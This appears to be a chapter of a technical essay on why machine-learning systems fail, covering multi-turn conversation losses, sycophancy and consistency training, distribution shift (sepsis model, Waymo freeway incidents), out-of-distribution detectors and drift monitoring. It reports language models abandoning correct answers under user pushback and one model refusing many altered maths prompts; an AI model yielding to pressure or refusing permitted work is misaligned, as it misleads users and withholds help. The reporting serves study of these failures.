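People rarely give every detail at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as coding, database queries and arithmetic into single details. A simulated user then gave the model at most one detail per turn. Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. When the model got the same details together as a bulleted list, it scored 95% as high as with the original instruction, so rewording explains little of the drop.

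The study ran each conversation ten times. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. If anything, the test was lenient, because a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

Laban and Hayashi attribute this inconsistency to models committing to an answer too early. A model asked "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" answers before it has been given the rate at which Jay makes snowballs. It assumes a rate and later builds on its wrong answer.

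*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that last step on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers replaced all of the model's earlier replies in 2,973 finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from a shorter conversation. The gain is small compared with the losses that Laban and Hayashi measured, perhaps because the deleted replies also contained useful work. Changing just one reply helped in 64% of 237 conversations that had gone badly. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so some of those successes must be luck.

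Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found a loss of 33% in a retest, down from 39%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to the bulleted list, and the old loss was about 36% on that basis. Accuracy also fell when users changed their request during the conversation, by up to about 30% in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026). *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that access to documents does not solve the problem, partly because a question asked in pieces retrieves different pages.

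Restating the task helps. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the details arrive | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a bulleted list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, with all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One per turn, with all earlier ones repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. The rest may have remained because the model's earlier replies were still in the conversation. A customer who gets stuck would probably do better to open a new chat and paste in the whole request, as in the second row. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) automates something similar by having a second model rewrite the user's messages as one explicit instruction.

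Training can reduce this inconsistency further. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught five small models to wait or ask when details were missing. They then trained each model to make its final answer in a long conversation match the one it would give if it received all the details in one message. On school mathematics, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores.

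### When the user merely disagrees

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to believe. An assistant is showing it if it changes its answer about a refund window just because a customer replies, "I don't think that's right."

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study of ten models on seven tasks in which asking only "Are you sure?" led the models to reverse 46% of their answers. Accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). Accuracy usually falls because a good model starts with more right answers than wrong ones, so more right answers are at risk of being changed. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time and reverses half its answers at random ends up at 50%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong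 to right.

Recent models still abandon correct answers when given arguments for a wrong one, some far more often than others. In *Who Flips?* (2026), counterarguments led GPT-5.1 to abandon 23.4% of its initially correct answers, Qwen3.5-35B 17.5%, and the older Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. Longer arguments had little more effect than shorter ones.

When a user disagrees with a model, what the user says matters more than the fact that they disagree. For short factual answers, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that almost the whole effect came from the alternative answer the user named. An airline should therefore worry more about a customer saying "I think it's 60 days" than one asking "Are you sure?" *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared eleven frontier models and found that their ranking under an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking under a bare challenge, so a single "sycophancy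 score" means little unless the exact pushback is reported with it.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

If a model answers a question correctly when the user expresses no opinion, that answer can be used to train the model to respond the same way when the user does express one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested this method, called consistency training, at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, added a line to the question such as "I like answer A" that favoured a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt.

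| Model | Avoided the suggested wrong answer | Accuracy with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The smaller models gained about 12 points without losing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve and became slightly less accurate. A variant that trained the model's activations to match, instead of its words, worked about as well overall. Using the model's own answers was important, since training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy to 66.4%.

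The method copies the model's answer to the plain question, so it makes a wrong answer just as stable as a right one. The test used new questions but the same kind of cue as in training, so it is unclear how well the resistance carries over to other kinds of pressure. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

### When the answer should change

That last risk is serious, because small differences in wording often matter. "My flight was cancelled" and "I cancelled my flight" share most of their words but lead to different refunds. A customer who says "your website says 60 days" is also disagreeing, but has given evidence that the assistant should check. Reversing a statement can also change its meaning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For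 example, even if all Basic fares are non-refundable, some non-refundable fares may not be Basic.

An assistant that replied "No" to every yes-or-no question would score 100% on agreement between its answers to equivalent questions. A test of prompt sensitivity therefore also needs pairs of questions that look alike but have different answers.

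## Failure on inputs unlike the training data

Unlike rewording a question, moving a system to a new hospital, changing its camera or closing a freeway lane changes the situation it has to handle. A model can fail in the new situation even if it did well on held-out test data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training.

One cause is that training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the answer in the training data, even if it doesn't do so elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning and argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it.

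Suppose a developer has 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds. In 95% of them, the waterbirds are in front of water and the landbirds in front of land. One possible rule is to classify each photograph by its background alone. Another is to classify it by the bird, which gives the right answer 90% of the time whatever the background.

| Rule | Held-out photographs | New place with backgrounds evenly mixed | Waterbirds on land |
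|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Bird | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Training favours the background rule because it makes fewer errors than the bird rule, and it would also score higher on a held-out test. If the developer gives the 50 exceptions as much total weight as the other 950 photographs, the background rule's weighted accuracy is only 50%, and training favours the bird rule.

Rebalancing requires knowing which photographs are the exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, identified likely exceptions by applying a fixed alteration to a trained model's inputs and checking which predictions changed, since predictions for the exceptions changed far more often. On Waterbirds, a standard test for this problem, rebalancing with the detected examples raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the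 true group labels.

### Measuring the loss

The drop in accuracy from held-out data to data from the new place can overstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the new data may be harder in itself. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, gives the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to separate, however much local training data the model has.

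So where they had enough data, they trained a second model on a mixture that included the new region and tested both models there. The wheat and satellite rows below use this comparison. The tumour and code rows compare performance in new places with performance on held-out data from the old ones, and the comments row compares performance on the worst-served demographic group with the average.

| Task | New conditions | Score in familiar conditions | Score in new conditions |
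|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Finding heads of wheat | Another continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identifying toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing method and class names in code | Other projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

These models are now old, and the losses are not typical of all shifts because Koh and colleagues chose datasets for their large drops. They left out others, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. The table is good evidence that a change of place can seriously reduce performance, but it does not show how often this happens.

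### When held-out accuracy is a good guide

A developer who has no data from the new place usually picks the model with the best held-out score. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this works by training more than 3,000 models and plotting each one's accuracy in familiar conditions against its accuracy in new ones. On several datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line after the researchers stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. For satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between models. Models still lost accuracy in the new conditions, but those that scored higher in familiar conditions generally scored higher in the new ones too.

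The tumour slides were an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

Later work suggests that such exceptions are more common than the averages imply. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard datasets for groups of examples on which models that do better in familiar conditions tend to do worse in new ones. Across all 71,433 chest X-rays from a new source, models' accuracies in familiar and new conditions had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, the correlation was −0.60. In particular, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

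Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed the reversal on models they had not used in the search, and random subsets did not show it, which suggests that the search did not find it by luck. The size of the problem varies, and on a set of sketches the largest subset showing the reversal held only 6% of the images.

Wrong labels in the training data are one possible reason why models that are more accurate on familiar inputs are sometimes less accurate on unfamiliar ones. A model that memorises mislabelled examples has to rely on irrelevant details, which can mislead it on other inputs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to produce this negative correlation.

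*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to check whether a ranking of models on held-out data is likely to hold on new data, without correct answers for the new data. The developer measures how often pairs of models agree with each other on the old data and on the new. In the paper's tests, agreement on new data plotted against agreement on old data followed a line when accuracy did, and not otherwise. If agreement doesn't follow a line, that is a warning not to trust the held-out ranking.

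### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic, a medical records software company, sells a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis despite raising alerts on 18% of all patients, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

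Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had skipped the tuning that should come before use. According to Jercich's report, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more patients, and its AUROC would have been the same because that measure covers every threshold. Epic's point about local tuning is stronger than its point about the threshold.

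Epic and the Michigan team also evaluated the tool differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official criteria and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Part of the gap in accuracy therefore comes from these differences in method rather than from the move to a new hospital.

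A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. The AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53, barely better than chance, for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model may have relied on signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for tests and antibiotics.

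*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on how location affects performance. It compared two versions of the model at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2, which each system had tuned on its own patients, scored 0.82 to 0.92, and 0.80 to 0.90 on predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

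Even so, the alert threshold at which version 2 caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

For the tumour classifier, "out of distribution" simply means slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. The term is harder to apply to a language model, because its training data may cover almost any subject and outsiders usually cannot search it. In the earlier example of a message in a rare language about three airlines, one of them bankrupt, each element probably occurs somewhere in the training data, but the combination may not.

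Researchers can use how hard people find an input to estimate how unfamiliar it is to a model, without access to the training data. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) does this for distorted images and finds that models usually beat people on images close to normal, while people often do better on heavily blurred ones. However, an image that is hard for people may still be familiar to a model that trained on blurred images.

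Dates show more reliably that a model has not seen a solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had proved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then cannot have memorised a proof, so it must produce any correct one by some means other than recall. Failure is harder to interpret, because mathematicians had not solved the problems either. The model must also write its proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check, so it may fail because it cannot translate a correct argument.

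Only the answers in such a test are new, since older texts contain the definitions and many useful techniques. The test also becomes less useful as proofs enter later training data, though evaluators can drop the solved conjectures and compare models on the rest.

### Altering familiar problems

Another approach is to change a familiar problem and see whether the model can still solve it. For GSM-Symbolic, researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which they interpreted as a sign of limited logical reasoning.

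Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. Some of the remaining effect arose because the new versions contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder.

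The criticism weakens the original conclusion but does not show that the models are unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points, so a real drop of a few points can easily go undetected. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models, so their results do not cover frontier systems.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new variants of each problem on every run, keeping the original calculation and answer, so that memorisation is less useful. It notes that earlier tests included few leading models and found smaller declines in them than in older or smaller models. In some of the paper's own examples, GPT-5 fails more often on the variant than on the original problem, but a few selected examples are weak evidence of a general decline.

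The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after altering the text in 13 ways. The frontier models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Those refusals are failures for a user who needs an answer, but they are not evidence of bad mathematics. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and all of it on some alterations.

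The best-known dispute is about how models handle longer problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested five reasoning models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on increasingly complex puzzles. Beyond a certain level of complexity, accuracy collapsed. Near that level, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the models' failures to the length of the required answer. A puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves N discs between pegs, takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. But most models failed before nine discs, and even nine discs take only 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, well within the models' limits. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the models cut their answers short anyway. It adds that the models could write a short program to solve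 the puzzle, which is good evidence that they had learned the method.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, found that both sides had valid arguments. One model almost never solved some medium-sized puzzles but did solve larger ones, so size alone cannot explain the failures. The models tested are well behind current ones.

I think the altered-problem tests are better at exposing weak models than at settling whether any model "really" reasons. On the 2026 evidence, superficial changes to a problem hurt frontier models much less than they hurt smaller open ones.

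### Driverless cars and closed freeway lanes

The driverless taxi company Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In Baron's report on the launch, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and a year later both had caused problems.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

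The cause of the failures is only partly known. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software did not always recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes another possible cause from the recall filing, that the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In that case, a car might have recognised the zone and driven in anyway. None of these reports gives a technical cause for the November incidents or describes the training data. The situation was rare but no longer new to Waymo, which had reported more than a dozen earlier incursions.

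Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also cites the company's own figures of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that its analysis of federal data shows a falling crash rate per mile. This record is compatible with the state's concern because, according to Waymo, the construction zone incidents in November involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in crash statistics.

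### How detectors work

A system could avoid some of these failures if it recognised unfamiliar inputs and stopped. Three common detectors for classifiers each compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The developer can set the threshold so that, say, 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass.

The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability, and flags the input if the classifier's most probable label is not probable enough. But the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it discards their overall level. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps that information:

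E(x) = −T ln Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

Here z_i is the score of label i and T is the temperature. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) explains that energy tends to be lower for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

Suppose an airline's classifier sorts photographs of damaged luggage into suitcases, pushchairs and guitar cases, and someone sends a photograph of a surfboard. With T = 1, the results might be:

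| Photograph | Scores | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase | 12, 4, 2 | 99.96% | −12.0 |
| Surfboard | 5, −3, −5 | 99.96% | −5.0 |

The highest probability is the same for both photographs, so only the energy score separates them.

The third detector measures distance in feature space. The developer runs the training images through the network and stores the activations from a late layer. For a new image, the detector finds the distance to its k-th nearest stored neighbour and flags the image if that distance is too large.

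None of these works for every kind of novelty, because all three depend on what the network has learned to represent. Training does little to make it represent details that don't help with the training task, so an input that is new only in those details can look familiar. Shortcuts cause a related problem. A waterbird on land combines a familiar bird with a familiar background, and a model that relies on the background will be confident and wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) notes that many detectors fail on such inputs when the shortcut is strong.

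A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models on four kinds of novelty. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of a standard model, but became very slightly worse above that level.

Detectors also identify unfamiliar inputs, while users care about wrong answers, and a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 versions of a classifier for radar images. The share of images that a distance detector classed as familiar correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of four datasets.

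Rare events make false alarms a serious cost. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 5,085 alarms per 100,000 inputs, of which 90 are real. (For factual answers from language models, the uncertainty methods described earlier are usually more practical.)

### What reduces the failures

Broader training data helps when it covers the way conditions will change. Miller and colleagues found that strongly varying the training images of tumour slides reduced the differences between models at the new hospital but did not eliminate them.

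Pretraining on a large, varied dataset has mixed results. In the same study, it changed the relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for wildlife photographs, but did not make performance at the new hospital more predictable. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) built a set of 1,000 correctly labelled images on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. Models based on CLIP, which had much broader pretraining, did not show this pattern. Increasing model size alone seems to help little. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image models lost less accuracy under changed conditions, but their higher accuracy on ordinary images explained the advantage.

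Training methods designed for unfamiliar inputs have rarely done clearly better than standard training. Koh and colleagues tried three, which clearly helped only on toxic comments, where they raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 56% to as much as 70%. One of them lowered average accuracy on the tumour slides from 70.3% to 59.5%, though repeated runs varied widely. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that careful standard training did as well as specialised methods across seven datasets.

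Testing each important group and site separately is more reliable because it reveals failures that an average hides. The four health systems that used version 2 of the sepsis model also tuned it on local patients. That may have contributed to its better results, but none of them tested the model without tuning, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The remaining option is to hand difficult cases to a person, which takes staff time. With version 2 of the sepsis model, staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so Waymo has stopped its freeway rides and continues to test on freeways with trained specialists in the driver's seat.

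## Degradation when the world changes

A model can also fail in the same setting where it was launched, because it stays the same while the people, prices and rules around it change.

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will default. Let x be what the model receives about an applicant and y be whether the applicant defaults. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it can be written in two ways:

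P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is the mix of applicants, and P(y|x) is the risk for each kind of applicant. Three changes have names of their own:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The lender advertises more widely and attracts more people with missed payments, who are as risky as such people always were.
- In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Defaults double in a slump, but defaulters have the same kinds of payment record as before.
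- In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. A large employer closes, and applicants with clean records default twice as often as they used to.

The table works through these cases for a model with a single input, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year.

| | Applicants with a missed payment | Default rate with a missed payment | Default rate without | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
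| At training | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 40% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Label shift | 24% | 49% | 11% | 20% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |

Until the loans fall due, the lender can see only the first column, which clearly shows the covariate shift but not the concept drift. The label shift looks like a small covariate shift, although the risk has risen sharply in both groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states more generally that identifying a change in P(y|x) requires correct answers, and that estimating the loss of performance from inputs alone requires further assumptions.

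Whether a change counts as concept drift depends partly on the model's inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that was trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there were vaccines and would greatly overestimate deaths afterwards. If the model received patients' vaccination status, the change would at least be visible in its input data.

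### How fast models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets about weather, flight delays, hospital waits and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations they simulated 20,000 deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it at a random later date. They divided its later error by its error at the time of training. Performance degraded with age in 91% of the combinations. The kind of model also mattered, as on one dataset where a linear model stayed accurate while a neural network performed well for a year and then broke down.

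The 91% figure is easy to misread because it comes from simulations, covers only models that predict quantities, and counts declines of any size. Later data, like data from a new place, may also be inherently harder to predict. For example, if a share price doubles, the same percentage error produces four times the squared error.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) avoids this by comparing an old model with one trained on data from the same year as the test. Later data can also be easier. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested image models on yearbook portraits. On later photographs, one model's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 70.7%, but the accuracy of another model, trained on portraits up to a more recent year, rose from 85.9% to 91.4%.

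The US Veterans Health Administration ranks more than 5 million patients by their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and flags the top 10% as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) found that 18.3% of the patients flagged in 2016 were hospitalised or died within 90 days, but only 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. AUROC and accuracy were stable throughout, and there was no significant drift before the pandemic.

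Most of the decline can be explained by the outcome becoming rarer, falling from 3.76% of patients to 2.97%. In 2016 the model caught about 48% of these cases. If it had ranked patients just as well in 2020 and still flagged 10% of them, about 14% of its flags would have been correct (0.48 × 2.97 / 10). Nineteen of the model's inputs also shifted, including the use of telehealth and hospital stays, but Kolla and colleagues found that removing them did not reduce the drift, which fits this explanation.

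*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives each system's scores before deployment, in the first six months and after that. A calibration slope below the ideal of 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low ones understated.

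| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration deteriorated within months while AUROC barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The decline correlated much more strongly with missing and delayed inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran, than with changes in the patients. These are correlations from four systems in one organisation, but they suggest that changes in data handling can harm a model's performance as much as changes in disease.

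### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk of dangerously low blood pressure. Its warning leads doctors to treat them at once, and only 20 develop it. In the records, the model appears to have overstated the risk threefold, even though the treatment prevented about 40 cases. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar case for septic shock and calls such a model a victim of its own success.

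A model retrained on those records would learn that such patients have a 20% risk. Doctors might then stop giving them early treatment, and the risk would return to 60%. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates can remove useful signals, and says that methods for telling those signals apart from ordinary drift still need research.

A prediction can also make itself come true. If a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever anyone does, and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the deaths will make the prediction look correct even if treatment would have saved some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* sets out when this happens and finds that worse discrimination (how well a model separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients) after deployment can be a sign that the model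 is helping. Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor measure of whether a model helps when people act on its predictions.

Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects a whole group, the lender cannot detect the mistake from later data. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed an estimate of a model's error that corrects for both these missing outcomes, known as selective labels, and covariate shift. On intensive care records, it came closer to the true error than methods that corrected for only one of them. The estimate requires that past decisions depended only on information in the records. A lender could instead collect the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the extra defaults.

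Borrowers react to models as well. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) describes a Kenyan bank where, according to one of its data scientists, customers who understood the scoring could raise their credit limits by putting more transactions through their accounts. The bank responded by basing 85% of the final score on credit bureau data.

### Stale knowledge in language models

A language model has a training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a fact such as who governs Pennsylvania as a series of answers, each correct for a certain period. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor for 2024. Wolf was governor at the cutoff, but Josh Shapiro had replaced him by 2024.

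Developers do not always disclose a model's training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by asking the model about recent events and finding the date after which its answers are no longer accurate.

A change before the cutoff can still leave a model out of date. If an airline shortened its refund window three months before the cutoff, the training text may contain many pages with the old figure and only a few with the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites tests in which four open-weight base models scored the previous holder of a position higher than the current one for 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes, although they could still retrieve the newer name. Adding one line with the date corrected 61% to 81% of these cases. An airline can easily put today's date in its assistant's instructions, but this doesn't help with changes that are missing from the training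 text.

Testing for stale knowledge takes some care:

- The test needs facts that stayed the same as well as facts that changed. *ViAdminShift* is built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform and includes units the reform left untouched, which would expose a model that assumes everything has changed.
- The format matters. *ViAdminShift* also cites a finding that models often choose the current answer in a multiple-choice question but give an outdated one in their own words.
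- Answer keys go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found benchmark questions on which models agreed with current web results and the official answer did not, so a test could mark a model down for being up to date.

### Looking for drift in the inputs

The usual measure of drift in banking is the population stability index (PSI), according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). It sorts customers into bins and compares the share in each bin now, P_j, with the share when the model was built, q_j:

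PSI = Σ_j (P_j − q_j) ln(P_j / q_j)

Suppose a lender sorts its applicants into three income bins.

| Income | At training | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln(0.45/0.50) = 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.20/0.30) = 0.041 |

The total is 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. But the rule doesn't account for the number of customers or bins. With ten bins and only 100 new customers, the PSI averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. The PSI is also infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not the other.

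A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the difference as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Testing each input variable separately can miss a change in how the variables relate to each other, so some teams train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.70 (chance is 0.5) for distinguishing emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 from those in the next six years.

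In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied a two-sample test to a classifier's outputs rather than the raw inputs, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The method found no shift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and those shifts came with a large loss of performance for some groups of patients. It detected no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but it did detect one in April 2020 when applied to 14-day windows.

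### Too many alarms

The Toronto model had 91 inputs. If a hospital tested each one for drift every day at the usual 5% significance level, it would get an average of four or five false alarms a day when there was no drift, and at least one on 99% of days if the tests were independent. Dividing the significance level by 91 would cut this to about 18 false alarms a year but make real changes harder to detect.

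Large samples also trigger alarms for changes that are real but trivial. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis that the distribution is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%, but the PSI is only 0.0001.

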